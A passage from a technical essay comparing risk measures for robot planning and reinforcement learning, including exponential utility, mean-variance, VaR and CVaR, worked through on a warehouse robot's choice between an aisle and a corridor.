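No other per-step penalty can avoid these failures in general, as Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. They consider runs that go on for ever, with a discount of at least 0.5, meaning that each step counts for at least half as much as the one before. They prove that if two Markovian rewards rank every possible run in the same order, then the total under one is the total under the other, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. Such a change, called affine, has no curve in it and preserves the ranking of averages, so the robot remains as risk-neutral as before.

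A small case shows why. Let the discount be 0.5, so that successive steps have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. Suppose there are three actions, with costs of 0, 1 and 2. A robot that always takes the action costing 1 has a total of 2. A robot that takes the action costing 2 once, and the free action ever after, also has a total of 2. Now replace the three costs with new charges g(0), g(1) and g(2). The two runs should still tie, so

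2 × g(1) = g(2) + g(0).

Consider two runs of two steps each, one with costs of 1 and 1 and the other with costs of 0 and 2. Both total 2, so any measure that depends only on the total must score them equally. If each step's cost is replaced by a penalty and the penalties are added up, the runs tie only when the penalty for 1 is exactly halfway between the penalties for 0 and 2, which puts the three penalties on a straight line. Squaring each cost breaks the tie, because the first run then scores 2 and the second scores 4.

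In the full proof, Skalse and Abate generalise this by describing each run by the discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. The total reward is a weighted sum of these times. With a discount of at least 0.5, a run that uses only two pairs can divide its time between them in any proportion, much as any fraction can be written in binary. This gives enough ties among runs to fix every charge, up to a scale and a shift. They conclude that no Markovian reward can reproduce the exponential, logarithmic, power or quadratic curves that economists use for risk aversion. They prove a similar result for most limits on a second cost.

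So if a designer reshapes the per-step cost, either the change is affine and the robot's attitude to risk stays the same, or the robot misjudges some runs that involve no risk. For example, if the aisle were blocked so that a collision there was certain, the tuned collision charge of 3,100 would make the robot accept a detour costing 3,000 to avoid harm worth 200.

The proof considers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including ones that could never happen in a given building, so it does not rule out an equivalence in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note that in an environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each end point, the cost of the last step can be set to any function of the total. The original warehouse junction is like this, and its only possible totals are 4, 7 and 200. Setting the penalty for a collision to 3,100 therefore has the same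 effect as a cautious curve that leaves 4 and 7 alone and raises 200 to 3,100. The equivalence ends when a robot can also reach a total of 200 by delay alone, because the delay then counts as 200 and the equally bad collision as 3,100.

The result also concerns whole rankings of policies. If a designer only wants one policy to come out best, and that policy assigns a fixed action to each state, a reward of 0 for the policy's chosen action and −1 for any other is enough. But the designer must already know the right policy to write that reward. Skalse and Abate insist on whole rankings because learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones sensibly. They don't know whether the result holds for discounts below 0.5, though almost everyone uses a discount of 0.9 or more.

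### The exponential exception

One family of curves lets the robot forget its past costs. A robot with exponential utility minimises the average of e^(βC), where C is the total cost and β is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. Because e^(β(a + b)) = e^(βa) × e^(βb), costs that add up inside the exponent multiply outside it. Write W(s) for the lowest achievable average of e^(β × future cost) from state s. Then

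W(s) = the minimum over actions of e^(β × cost of this step) × the average of W(next state).

This is like the ordinary planning equation, with multiplication in place of addition. Past cost multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so it can't change which score is lowest. For example, with β = 0.2, a sure cost of 5 scores 2.72 at the start of the run, and a coin flip between 0 and 8 scores 2.98. After the robot has accumulated a cost of 10, both scores are 7.39 times as large, at 20.1 and 22.0, and it still chooses the sure 5.

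Howard and Matheson worked out this approach for multi-step decisions in 1972, and Koenig and Simmons built on it. They express it through the certainty equivalent, which is the sure cost that the robot rates equal to a gamble. For exponential utility it is

(1/β) × ln(average of e^(βC)),

which researchers also call the entropic risk. If every outcome becomes more expensive by 10, the certainty equivalent rises by exactly 10. Koenig and Simmons report that only straight lines and exponentials have this property, which makes them the only curves under which a planner can always ignore past cost.

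This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate. They rule out a per-step reward whose sum reproduces the exponential of the total, whereas the designer here changes the planning equation instead. Ordinary reinforcement-learning software, which adds up rewards, therefore won't solve it. Koenig and Simmons convert the problem into an ordinary one for agents that like risk, but only by altering the transition probabilities. In one example, a gripper's probability of placing a block correctly falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the converted problem, and half of all attempts end in an imaginary dead end that is worth nothing.

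For cautious agents, the altered probabilities add up to more than 1, and the calculation can go badly wrong. Suppose a gripper fails with probability p, each attempt costs 1, and the robot keeps trying until it succeeds. The average of e^(βC) is

(1 − p) × e^β / (1 − p × e^β)

as long as p × e^β is below 1. Otherwise the average is infinite. With e^β = 2, any gripper that fails at least half the time is infinitely bad, so the robot can't tell a gripper that fails 60% of the time from one that fails 90% of the time, though one needs 2.5 attempts on average and the other 10. Worse, software that solves the planning equation without checking will put p = 0.6 into the formula and get −4. An average of positive numbers can't be negative, but a planner looking for the lowest score would choose this plan over every sound one. Koenig and Simmons say that careful initialisation or a small extension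 of the algorithm prevents the error.

### The unit of cost matters

The parameter β has a unit of its own, and a designer who forgets this can change the robot's behaviour by accident. Return to the junction, and suppose that its costs (4 or, once in a thousand runs, 200 for the aisle, and 7 for the corridor) are in minutes and β = 0.02. The certainty equivalent of the aisle is

50 × ln(0.999 × e^0.08 + 0.001 × e^4) = 6.4 minutes,

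so the robot takes the aisle. Now suppose a colleague rewrites the software to record time in seconds and leaves β alone. The aisle costs 240 or 12,000 seconds, and its certainty equivalent is about 11,655 seconds, or 194 minutes. The robot takes the corridor, and would still take it if the corridor took three hours.

The correct conversion divides β by 60, because β is a rate per unit of cost. Calculating β from the owner's answers instead of typing in a number is an easy way to avoid the mistake. The owner in the previous section set a threshold of 1 in 2,000 for choosing the aisle over the corridor, and 1 in 1,000 for using the aisle when the corridor was shut. Setting the certainty equivalent at each threshold equal to the cost of the safe option (7 or 20) gives β = 0.026 and 0.034 per minute, so the two answers still conflict under an exponential curve.

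Majumdar and Pavone propose a rule called positive homogeneity, under which multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number. They defend it as a change of units. The exponential breaks this rule if β stays fixed. When costs are only converted from minutes to seconds, the rule is clearly right, and adjusting β restores it. But costs can also be multiplied because the robot now carries cargo worth 60 times as much. An owner might reasonably accept a small gamble but refuse the same gamble at 60 times the stakes, and an exponential with a fixed β represents that owner correctly.

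Discounting causes a problem for the exponential curve for the same reason. With a discount of 0.99, a cost at step 300 has a weight of about 0.05. An exponential curve is less cautious about small stakes, so the same gamble looks more attractive the later it comes. The robot can still ignore the cost it has already accumulated, but its best action depends on how many steps have passed.

### Learning with an exponential objective

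Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, built two algorithms that learn from experience using the exponential. One, an actor-critic, trains one component to choose actions and another that uses the multiplicative equation to estimate how well things will go from each state. They also explain why a program trained this way may cope better when the world differs from its training. Minimising the entropic risk is the same as preparing for an opponent who may worsen the odds but is penalised for moving them away from their true values.

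In the aisle, with β = 0.02 per minute, the robot behaves as if the chance of a collision were 4.8% rather than 0.1%. At those odds, the aisle's average cost is 13.4 minutes. Subtracting the opponent's penalty of 7.0 minutes for distorting the odds gives the earlier figure of 6.4 minutes. A larger β lowers the penalty for the same distortion.

To test this, they trained programs to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a simulated cart, then changed the length to values between 0.2 and 0.8. The risk-neutral program did much worse when the length changed, and they report that the exponential version was more robust. Balancing a pole is a very simple task, so this is modest evidence that the method would help robots that work around people.

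Noorani and colleagues note that for small β, the exponential objective is close to the average cost plus β/2 times the variance. The approximation needs β times the loss to be small. For the aisle, it gives 4.6 minutes instead of the true 6.4, because a loss of 200 times a β of 0.02 is 4.

The larger difficulty is numerical. In the version of the junction measured in seconds, the program would have to handle e^240, a number with 105 digits. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks can only represent numbers of up to 39 digits. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrated the problem on the same pole-balancing task by training networks to estimate the exponential directly, at four settings of β between −1 and 1. The paper uses rewards, so a negative β means caution. At the cautious settings the estimates and the learning signal shrank almost to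 zero, and at the risk-seeking settings they grew by orders of magnitude. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy.

A similar failure occurred in a ten-by-ten grid with a cliff, where each step costs 1, a fall costs 10, and the agent sometimes slips. At β = −1 the agent took a long path away from the edge, and at β = 1 it walked right beside the edge. At β = −10 its value estimates exploded and it never learned to reach its goal. The agent stored its values in a table and used no neural network, so the instability comes from the exponential itself.

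Granados and Pacheco reduce the instability by having the network learn the logarithm of the exponential, then rescaling and clipping the learning signal. Their agents then solved the pole task with all four settings. They also tested three simulated walking and swimming robots whose rewards became very noisy in one region. The agents mostly stayed out of that region, scored about as well as other cautious methods, and beat an earlier exponential actor-critic on all three robots. Granados and Pacheco say that their method may still be unstable in some settings and that the user has to tune β for each task. Tuning β until the behaviour looks right would bring back cost function hacking, with one parameter instead of many. Their algorithm also applies a discount inside the recursion while keeping β the same at every step, so it doesn't exactly optimise the exponential of the discounted total.

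### The case for shaping the total

None of this is a reason to avoid the expected utility of the total cost as an objective. If the curve always rises, a plan that costs at least as much as another in every outcome can never score better, so the robot can't be irrational in Majumdar and Pavone's strict sense. Koenig and Simmons note that maximising expected utility is rational for anyone who accepts the theory's axioms and has unlimited planning resources. Average cost is the special case where the curve is a straight line, and the probability of reaching the goal is the case where the curve has two values, one for success and one for failure.

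Majumdar and Pavone object that people's choices violate the theory, but a designer may want the robot to be more consistent than its owner.

Expected utility conflicts more deeply with the axioms that Majumdar and Pavone propose for robots. One axiom, translation invariance, requires that adding a sure cost of 10 to every outcome raises the risk by exactly 10. Koenig and Simmons found that only linear and exponential utilities have this property. Another axiom, positive homogeneity, rules out the exponentials. Someone who accepts all the axioms must therefore give up every curved utility, which leaves only the average cost. They would have to get caution from another kind of formula.

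The owner's answers to two questions help decide which approach to use. The first is whether the robot should treat its next gamble differently on a run that has already gone badly. If it should, as with the nearly empty battery, the designer needs a curve on the total and a robot that keeps track of its running total. The second is whether the owner would give up more than ten times as much to avoid a gamble when everything at stake is ten times as large. An exponential curve fits an owner who answers no to the first question and yes to the second.

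## Adding a variance or tail measure to the total cost

A designer who wants a cautious robot, but also translation invariance and positive homogeneity, has to score the whole distribution of total cost, for instance by adding a penalty for spread to the average or by averaging only the worst runs. Such formulas are easy to invent, but some make a robot act absurdly, so Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that a risk metric should satisfy.

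### Six axioms

"How Should a Robot Assess Risk?" motivates its axioms by imagining a government agency that requires each robot's owner to deposit money before the robot may operate. The deposit must be large enough to convince the agency that the owner can pay for whatever happens. If Z is the robot's uncertain total cost, the risk metric ρ sets the deposit at ρ(Z). A risk-neutral agency would ask for the average cost, and an extremely cautious one for the worst possible cost. The example requires costs to be in money, so the paper assumes they are.

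| Axiom | Formula | What it means for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more than another needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A sure extra cost of 10 adds 10 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kZ) = k × ρ(Z) for k ≥ 0 | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits combined |
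| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Two robots that always fail together get no discount |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the costs and their odds matter, whichever events cause them |

Monotonicity rules out behaviour that is irrational in Majumdar and Pavone's strict sense. Subadditivity reflects the benefit of diversification. If two robots rarely fail on the same day, money set aside for one can often pay for the other. Finance researchers call a metric coherent if it satisfies the first four axioms in the table.

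### Why a variance penalty rewards waste

The oldest penalty for spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which Harry Markowitz used in the 1950s to choose investments. It is also popular in robotics. The robot minimises

E[Z] + λ × Var[Z],

where E[Z] is the average total cost and λ sets the degree of caution.

Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4, so the second never costs less and sometimes costs more. But with λ = 1, the mean plus variance is 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75 for the first and 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.44 for the second, so the robot picks the second. Variance penalizes costs below the average as well as costs above it, which raises the first controller's score for its cost of 1.

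A robot that minimises the mean plus the variance of its total cost may waste fuel on purpose if it can act after seeing a chance outcome. Suppose its cost is the fuel it burns, and chance sets this to 1 or 4 units with equal probability. If the robot burns no extra fuel, the mean is 2.5 and the variance is 2.25, for a score of 4.75. If it burns 2 extra units whenever the cost would have been 1, the cost is 3 or 4, the mean is 3.5 and the variance is 0.25. This lowers the score to 3.75, so the robot will waste 2 units of fuel whenever it gets the lower cost.

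A little calculus shows when this happens. Adding a small cost to an outcome with probability p changes the score, per unit added, by

p × (1 + 2λ × (cost of that outcome − average cost)).

When the objective is the mean cost plus λ times the variance, its derivative with respect to one outcome's cost is negative if that outcome costs less than the average by more than 1/(2λ). With λ = 1, the agent can lower its objective by wasting a little on any run that costs more than half a unit below average.

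A reviewer can use this to check a real objective. The warehouse owner's threshold of 1 in 2,000 for the aisle corresponds to λ = 0.151. With that λ, the robot improves its score by wasting time on any run that costs more than 3.3 below the average. An ordinary trip through the aisle costs only about 0.1 less than the average, so the robot has no reason to waste time at the junction. But suppose the robot also uses a lift, which is there for half its trips, and a trip costs 4 when the lift is there and 12 when it isn't. The robot then improves its score by idling for about 1.4 minutes on the quick trips before it delivers the parcel.

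Mean-variance satisfies two of Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms, law invariance and translation invariance, although they report only the first. Translation invariance holds because adding a constant c to every outcome raises the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged, so the score rises by exactly c. Mean-variance does fail the other four axioms. Doubling every cost quadruples the variance, which breaks positive homogeneity. For the same reason, the combined score of two robots with identical costs is more than twice the score of one, which breaks subadditivity and comonotone additivity.

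A designer who wants to penalise spread without rewarding waste can count only the costs above the average. The standard upper semideviation is the square root of the average squared overshoot, with runs below the average counting as zero. The average cost plus at most 1 times this semideviation is monotone, and Wang and Chapman list it among the coherent metrics. The two controllers score 3.29 and 3.39, which is the right order. In the example with a cost of 1 or 4, wasting 2 after good luck raises the score from 3.56 to 3.85.

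### Planning with variance is hard

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, study step-by-step problems like the warehouse robot's, which are formally called Markov decision processes. They note that an agent that has received unexpectedly large rewards early on may seek losses later to keep the variance small.

One of their proofs includes an example of this, although they use it to show the value of memory. An agent can stop with nothing, or take a step that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. After that step, it can collect a further reward of 1 or decline it. The total must have zero variance. An agent that doesn't remember the first reward can't take the step without variance in its total, so it stops with 0. An agent that remembers accepts the second reward if the first was 0 and declines it if the first was 1, so its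 total is always 1. But half the time it declines a guaranteed reward, and if it always accepted, its total would be 1 or 2.

Choosing actions at random can also increase an agent's average reward under a variance limit. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, a risky one gives an average reward of 1 with a variance of 1, and the variance must not exceed 0.5. An agent that has to commit to one action must choose the safe one and gets 0. If it instead takes the risky action at random a quarter of the time, it averages 0.25 with a variance of 0.44. A variance limit can therefore make a robot choose its actions at random, which its owner might find odd.

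The planning itself is computationally hard. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this by turning a known hard puzzle, splitting a list of whole numbers into two piles with equal sums, into a planning problem. Half of all runs end at once with a total of 0. The other half pass through one stage for each number, where the agent chooses to add the number to its total or subtract it. The variance is zero only if those runs also total 0. With the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, the agent can achieve this by adding 3 and 8 and subtracting 5 and 6. Any method that could always tell whether a zero-variance plan exists would also solve the puzzle, and no known method does that quickly for every list.

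The difficulty depends on the size of the numbers. If every reward is a whole number between −K and K and the run has T steps, the running total can take at most 2KT + 1 values, so a planner can add it to the state. A robot with 1,000 locations, 100 steps and costs of up to 200 per step has about 40 million combinations of location and running total, which a computer can handle. Mannor and Tsitsiklis then use ordinary linear programming, because the average total and the average squared total are simple sums over these combinations, though the variance is not. Even so, they could only approximate the best trade-off between average and variance. If the robot can't remember its running total, the problem stays hard even when all the numbers are small. Fourteen years later, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still described the problem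 as having no efficient solution.

### Robots that learned with a spread penalty

Robots have nevertheless learned useful behaviour from objectives of this kind. In *Variable Risk Control via Stochastic Optimization*, Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto used uBot-5, a 19 kg two-armed robot that balances on two wheels. They minimised the average cost plus κ times the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Standard deviation has the same unit as cost, so κ stays the same when the unit changes.

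In one experiment, a 3.3 kg weight swung into the robot, which could not stay up using its wheels alone and had to learn a helpful arm movement. The cost was a tenth of the motor energy, plus 5 if the robot failed to recover. After 45 trials, about two and a half minutes of experience, the program had a model of how the average cost and its spread varied with the arm movement. The researchers could then change κ, the weight on spread, and pick a new movement without further learning. They tested four settings ten times each. The cautious setting (κ = 2) and the neutral one (κ = 0) gave nearly the same movement, and both were reliable. At κ = −2, which rewards spread, the robot threw its arms up and sideways and failed about half the time.

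In another experiment the robot lifted a 1 kg bottle of detergent while balancing. It first learned a risk-neutral lift in 30 trials. The researchers then raised the cost of rolling about, as if the workspace had shrunk, and used the model to choose a cautious lift. Its cost varied significantly less than that of the neutral lift chosen for the same workspace, and its average cost was slightly but not significantly higher. Five more trials of cautious learning lowered the average cost too.

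The robot didn't waste energy after good luck in these experiments, but it had little opportunity to, because it chose its whole arm movement in advance and couldn't react to an easy push. The objective itself would allow waste. In the example with a cost of 1 or 4, the score at κ = 2 is 2.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 5.5. If the robot adds 3 whenever it is lucky, the cost is always 4 and the score falls to 4.

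The samples are also far too small to measure the risk of rare disasters. *Variable Risk Dynamic Mobile Manipulation*, an earlier account of the lifting experiment by Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto, suggests a cautious κ for part of a nuclear power plant, where even rare failures matter. But 30 trials would miss a one-in-a-thousand failure 97% of the time, and the estimated spread would then be too low. Kuindersma and colleagues say that how to choose the risk setting for a given task is an important open problem.

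### Value at Risk

Banks long used Value at Risk (VaR), which measures bad outcomes rather than spread. The VaR at level α is the smallest z for which the total cost has at most probability α of exceeding z.

Majumdar and Pavone show the weakness of VaR with two plans. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3, the VaR of the first plan is 2 and that of the second is 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR takes the second. It accepts a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion to lower its VaR by 0.01, because VaR ignores how far the cost goes past the threshold.

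In the warehouse, the VaR of the aisle at α = 0.05 is 4, because the chance of a collision is below 5%. It would still be 4 if a collision cost 200 million. If the designer lowers α below 0.001, the VaR jumps to 200. Small changes in the estimated collision chance can cause the same jump when that chance is close to α.

VaR is also not subadditive. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 4% chance of a collision costing 200, and otherwise costs 4. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of 4. The chance that at least one collides is 7.8%, so together they have a VaR of 204. An agency that set deposits by VaR would ask for a total of 8 if the owner registered the robots separately and 204 if they registered them together.

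### Conditional Value at Risk

CVaR looks past the threshold and averages the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of trips through the aisle include every collision, which accounts for 0.1% of trips, and the other 4.9% are ordinary trips costing 4. The average is

(0.001 × 200 + 0.049 × 4) / 0.05 = 7.92.

The corridor always costs 7, so the robot takes it. For the two plans where VaR was misleading, CVaR at α = 0.3 is 2.67 for the first and about 6.7 billion for the second. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, changed its guidelines to replace VaR with CVaR for measuring market risk.

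Designers should check whether α in their software means the fraction of outcomes in the tail or the fraction outside it. Majumdar and Pavone's formula averages over the worst α of outcomes, but their text describes the tail as the worst 1 − α. A designer who enters 0.95, intending to average the worst 5%, may get the average of the worst 95%. For the aisle, that average is 4.21, and the robot goes back to choosing the aisle.

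A second formula explains a good deal about how CVaR behaves:

CVaR = the minimum over s of [ s + (1/α) × the average of max(Z − s, 0) ].

Here s is a threshold, and the best choice of s is the VaR. At α = 0.05, the formula adds 20 times the average excess above the threshold to the threshold itself. For the aisle, s is 4 and the average excess is 0.001 × 196 = 0.196, so the score is 4 + 20 × 0.196 = 7.92 again.

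Like the entropic risk and every coherent metric, CVaR can be read as preparing for an opponent who worsens the odds. For CVaR, the opponent faces no penalty but can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 1/α. With α = 0.05, the opponent in the aisle raises the collision chance from 0.1% to 2%, and the average cost at those odds is 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 200 = 7.92. An owner who suspects the collision estimate could be 20 times too low could choose α = 0.05 for that reason alone.

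The table compares the measures at the junction, using λ = 1 for the variance, a weight of 1 for the semideviation, β = 0.02 for the entropic risk, and α = 0.05 for VaR and CVaR. The axioms follow Majumdar and Pavone, except for the correction to mean-variance.

| Measure | Axioms it breaks | Aisle | Route (corridor scores 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | None | 4.20 | Aisle |
| Average plus variance | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity | 42.57 | Corridor |
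| Average plus standard upper semideviation | Comonotone additivity | 10.39 | Corridor |
| Entropic risk | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity | 6.4 | Aisle |
| VaR | Subadditivity | 4 | Aisle |
| CVaR | None | 7.92 | Corridor |
| Worst case | None | 200 | Corridor |

Minimising CVaR over a long run takes a lot of computation because the robot must again keep track of its past costs. Wang and Chapman report computing times from their earlier simulations. For a thermostat, the exponential objective took 2 minutes and CVaR took 25, on the same four processor cores. For a stormwater system with two state variables, the exponential took 10 minutes and CVaR took 136 hours on 30 cores. They hadn't written the code for speed, so the ratio matters more than the times. A plan that minimises the CVaR of the total cost can also stop looking best once the run is under way.

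### When a collision penalty gives the same answer

CVaR multiplies the excess cost of a collision by 20, so a designer could get the same result by applying that multiplier directly. A collision costs 196 more than an ordinary trip. Multiplying this excess by 20 gives 3,920, and the expected cost of the aisle becomes 4 + 0.001 × 3,920 = 7.92. In general, if there is a single kind of accident that always has the same severity and has probability below α, minimising CVaR is the same as minimising an expected cost with the excess multiplied by 1/α.

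In the simplest case, a tail measure does nothing that a well-chosen penalty can't. It doesn't prevent cost function hacking either. Any α below 0.065 sends the robot into the corridor, and a designer who keeps lowering α until the route changes is repeating the tuning that produced the charge of 3,100. The owner's indifference point should still determine α. A threshold of 1 in 2,000 gives α = 0.033.

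The penalised cost and the CVaR no longer match once accidents stop being rare. In a blocked aisle, where a collision is certain, the penalised cost is 3,924 but the CVaR is only 200, because CVaR can never exceed the worst possible cost.

The penalty and CVaR also stop agreeing when one run contains many chances of an accident. Suppose the robot crosses the warehouse 100 times on a mission. With the penalty, the aisle scores 100 × 7.92 = 792 and the corridor 700, so the penalty still favours the corridor. But CVaR applied to the mission's total cost favours the aisle. About 90.5% of missions through the aisle have no collision and cost 400, about 9.1% have one and cost 596, and about 0.5% have more. The worst 5% of missions average 1.1 collisions and a cost of about 615, compared with 700 for the corridor.

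The difference comes from the threshold s in the second formula for CVaR. On a single trip s is 4, so the whole excess cost of a collision counts 20 times. Over 100 trips s is 596, which already includes one collision, so only a second or third collision counts 20 times.

No single multiplier on the excess cost works for both the mission and a single trip. Using 11 instead of 20 would match the mission's CVaR, but on a single trip it gives the aisle a score of 6.16, and the robot would no longer choose the corridor. As the number of crossings grows, CVaR per crossing approaches the expected cost. For 10,000 crossings, CVaR is about 43,300, or 4.3 per crossing, compared with an expected cost of 4.2.

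Whether that is reasonable depends on what the owner is worried about. If the worry is repair bills, it makes sense to let more trips even out the risk. But a worker in the aisle doesn't benefit from averaging over the robot's other 99 trips. The designer therefore has to decide the period over which to add up costs before choosing α, and ask the owner about gambles over that same period. If the owner chose α while thinking about one trip, applying it to a month's total cost will make the robot much less cautious.

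### What CVaR leaves out

CVaR ignores costs outside the tail. Suppose one plan has a cost of 4 on 95% of runs and 20 on the rest, and another has a cost of 19 on 95% of runs and 19.9 on the rest. At α = 0.05, the first plan has a CVaR of 20 and the second 19.9. A robot minimizing CVaR therefore chooses the second plan, even though its cost is 15 higher on 95% of runs and only 0.1 lower on the rest.

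This doesn't break monotonicity, because the second plan has a lower cost in the worst cases. If its tail cost were also 20, it would never cost less than the first plan, and CVaR would rate the two equal. Monotonicity allows this tie, since it only forbids giving the higher-cost plan a lower score. But a robot that breaks the tie at random would choose the second plan half the time, even though it has no advantages.

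The usual remedy is to mix CVaR with the average:

(1 − w) × E[Z] + w × CVaR(Z),

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, the first plan scores 12.4 and the second 19.5, so the robot takes the first. Any saving now improves the score, however ordinary the run on which it occurs, so the ties disappear too. At the junction, a mixture with α = 0.05 favours the corridor only if w is above 0.75.

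CVaR at α = 1 is the average, because the "worst" fraction then includes every run, and CVaR approaches the worst case as α goes to zero. Mixtures of CVaRs at any number of levels, with weights that add up to 1, are called distortion risk metrics. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that these are exactly the metrics that satisfy all six axioms, so a designer who accepts the axioms only has to choose the weights.

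The theorem also lets the designer check whether the owner's answers are consistent with the axioms. If a collision becomes twice as likely, its contribution to any CVaR, or to any mixture of CVaRs, at most doubles. The warehouse owner would pay 3 more than the cost of an ordinary trip to avoid a collision chance of 1 in 2,000, and 16 more to avoid a chance of 1 in 1,000. Since 16 is more than twice 3, no metric that satisfies the six axioms can fit both answers. Unless the owner revises an answer, the designer has to give up an axiom.

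### Objections to the axioms

Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply everywhere. Their example is a humanoid robot that tries to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. Its cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away. Subadditivity compares the risk of doing both tasks together with the risks of doing each separately, but the robot can't separate them because it has only one body. They ask whether such low-level control needs different axioms, and suggest that diversification matters mainly for high-level decisions.

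Sometimes an owner has reason to reject monotonicity because they want each run to come out the same, even though it looks like the hardest axiom to reject, since nobody wants a robot to waste fuel. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process that deposits a material on a surface. The manufacturer wants as much material as possible, but also wants all the parts to be alike. After a lucky start, a controller that deposits less than it could is doing what the manufacturer wants. In that case, the amount deposited is a poor measure of a part's value. A designer who wants to keep monotonicity could instead define each part's cost as its distance from a target thickness, so that depositing less after a lucky start would lower the cost.

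Wang and Chapman mostly defend the axioms, but they suggest different measures for different situations. They think it may be appropriate to penalise the variance of a car's distance from its planned path during a normal drive. In a crash, the largest acceleration the passengers experience may matter most. They reject variance for floods, because water below the average level does less harm than water above it.

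Much of the argument depends on the deposit story, which makes translation invariance and positive homogeneity nearly obvious because amounts of money add and scale. The story fits the owner's bills well but an injured pedestrian less well, since a larger deposit doesn't make the injury any more acceptable to them, and ten injuries may be more than ten times as bad as one if they overwhelm the local hospital.

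Law invariance can mislead a designer who scores robots one at a time. Suppose two models of backup robot each fail on one day in ten. One fails independently of the main robot, and the other fails on the same days as the main robot, perhaps because both use the same wireless network. Their costs have the same distribution, so any law-invariant metric gives the two backups the same risk score, although the second is useless when the owner needs it. Applying the metric to the fleet's total cost captures the difference.

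## Keeping the risk measure consistent as the task unfolds

CVaR satisfies all six axioms, but a robot that applies it to the total cost can still contradict itself partway through a run. The axioms cover a single assessment of risk. A robot that acts step by step may reassess its risk as it learns more, and the axioms don't require the new assessment to agree with the old one.

### A plan that is acceptable only after the coin lands

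Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with a tree of chance events in which the robot has only one policy and incurs its whole cost at the end. They use CVaR over the worst two thirds of outcomes and call a plan acceptable if its CVaR is at most 0. Suppose a fair coin determines the possible final costs, where a negative cost is a gain. After heads they are 20, −20 and −20, and after tails they are 2, −2 and −2, with the three outcomes in each case equally likely.

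After heads, the worst two thirds of the outcomes are 20 and one of the −20s, which average 0. After tails, they are 2 and one of the −2s, which also average 0. The plan is therefore acceptable whichever way the coin falls. Before the flip, though, the worst four of the six equally likely outcomes are 20, 2, −2 and −2, which average 4.5, so the robot rejects the plan. In the deposit story, the agency would demand 4.5 before the flip and always return all of it afterwards.

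This breaks time consistency, which requires that if one plan is less risky than another in every situation at the next step, it is also less risky now. Given a choice between the coin plan and a certain cost of 1, the robot prefers the certain cost before the flip, but after the flip, whichever way the coin lands, it rates the coin plan at 0 and prefers that.

The contradiction arises because the imaginary opponent who worsens the odds can make a cost of 20 after heads more likely by acting before the coin flip than by waiting for it. With α = 2/3, the opponent can multiply any probability by at most 1.5. After heads, that raises the chance of a cost of 20 from 1/3 to at most 1/2. Before the flip, the opponent can raise each of the four worst outcomes from 1/6 to 1/4, which leaves no probability for the other two. Both of those are heads outcomes, so heads then always leads to a cost of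 20.

Majumdar and Pavone say that a risk measure that is inconsistent over time can make a robot seek losses on purpose, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis's agent does when it declines a guaranteed reward. The robot may also treat a state as dangerous even though it is favourable under every possible course of events, as in the coin example, or conclude that a problem can be solved within a risk limit even though every possible course of events would break that limit.

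A robot that evaluates a fixed plan by CVaR, with the same α throughout, can refuse a plan needlessly, but it can't approve one at the start that it will judge too risky however the coin lands. The opponent can always leave the coin's odds unchanged and worsen only the later odds, so the CVaR at the start is at least the average of the later CVaRs. If all of those exceed the limit, the CVaR at the start does too.

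### Changing plans halfway

An inconsistent risk measure can lead a robot to abandon its own plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with rewards, so higher is better and CVaR averages the lowest outcomes. An agent starts at A, where going left gives a sure −4. Going right gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to B. At B, a safe option gives 0, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

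With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach B if the agent goes right. Planning to play safe at B gives a CVaR of 0, and planning to gamble gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it reaches B, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes are all −2, so gambling now has a CVaR of −2 and the agent plays safe instead. Measured from the start, its CVaR is then 0, although gambling would have given 0.7.

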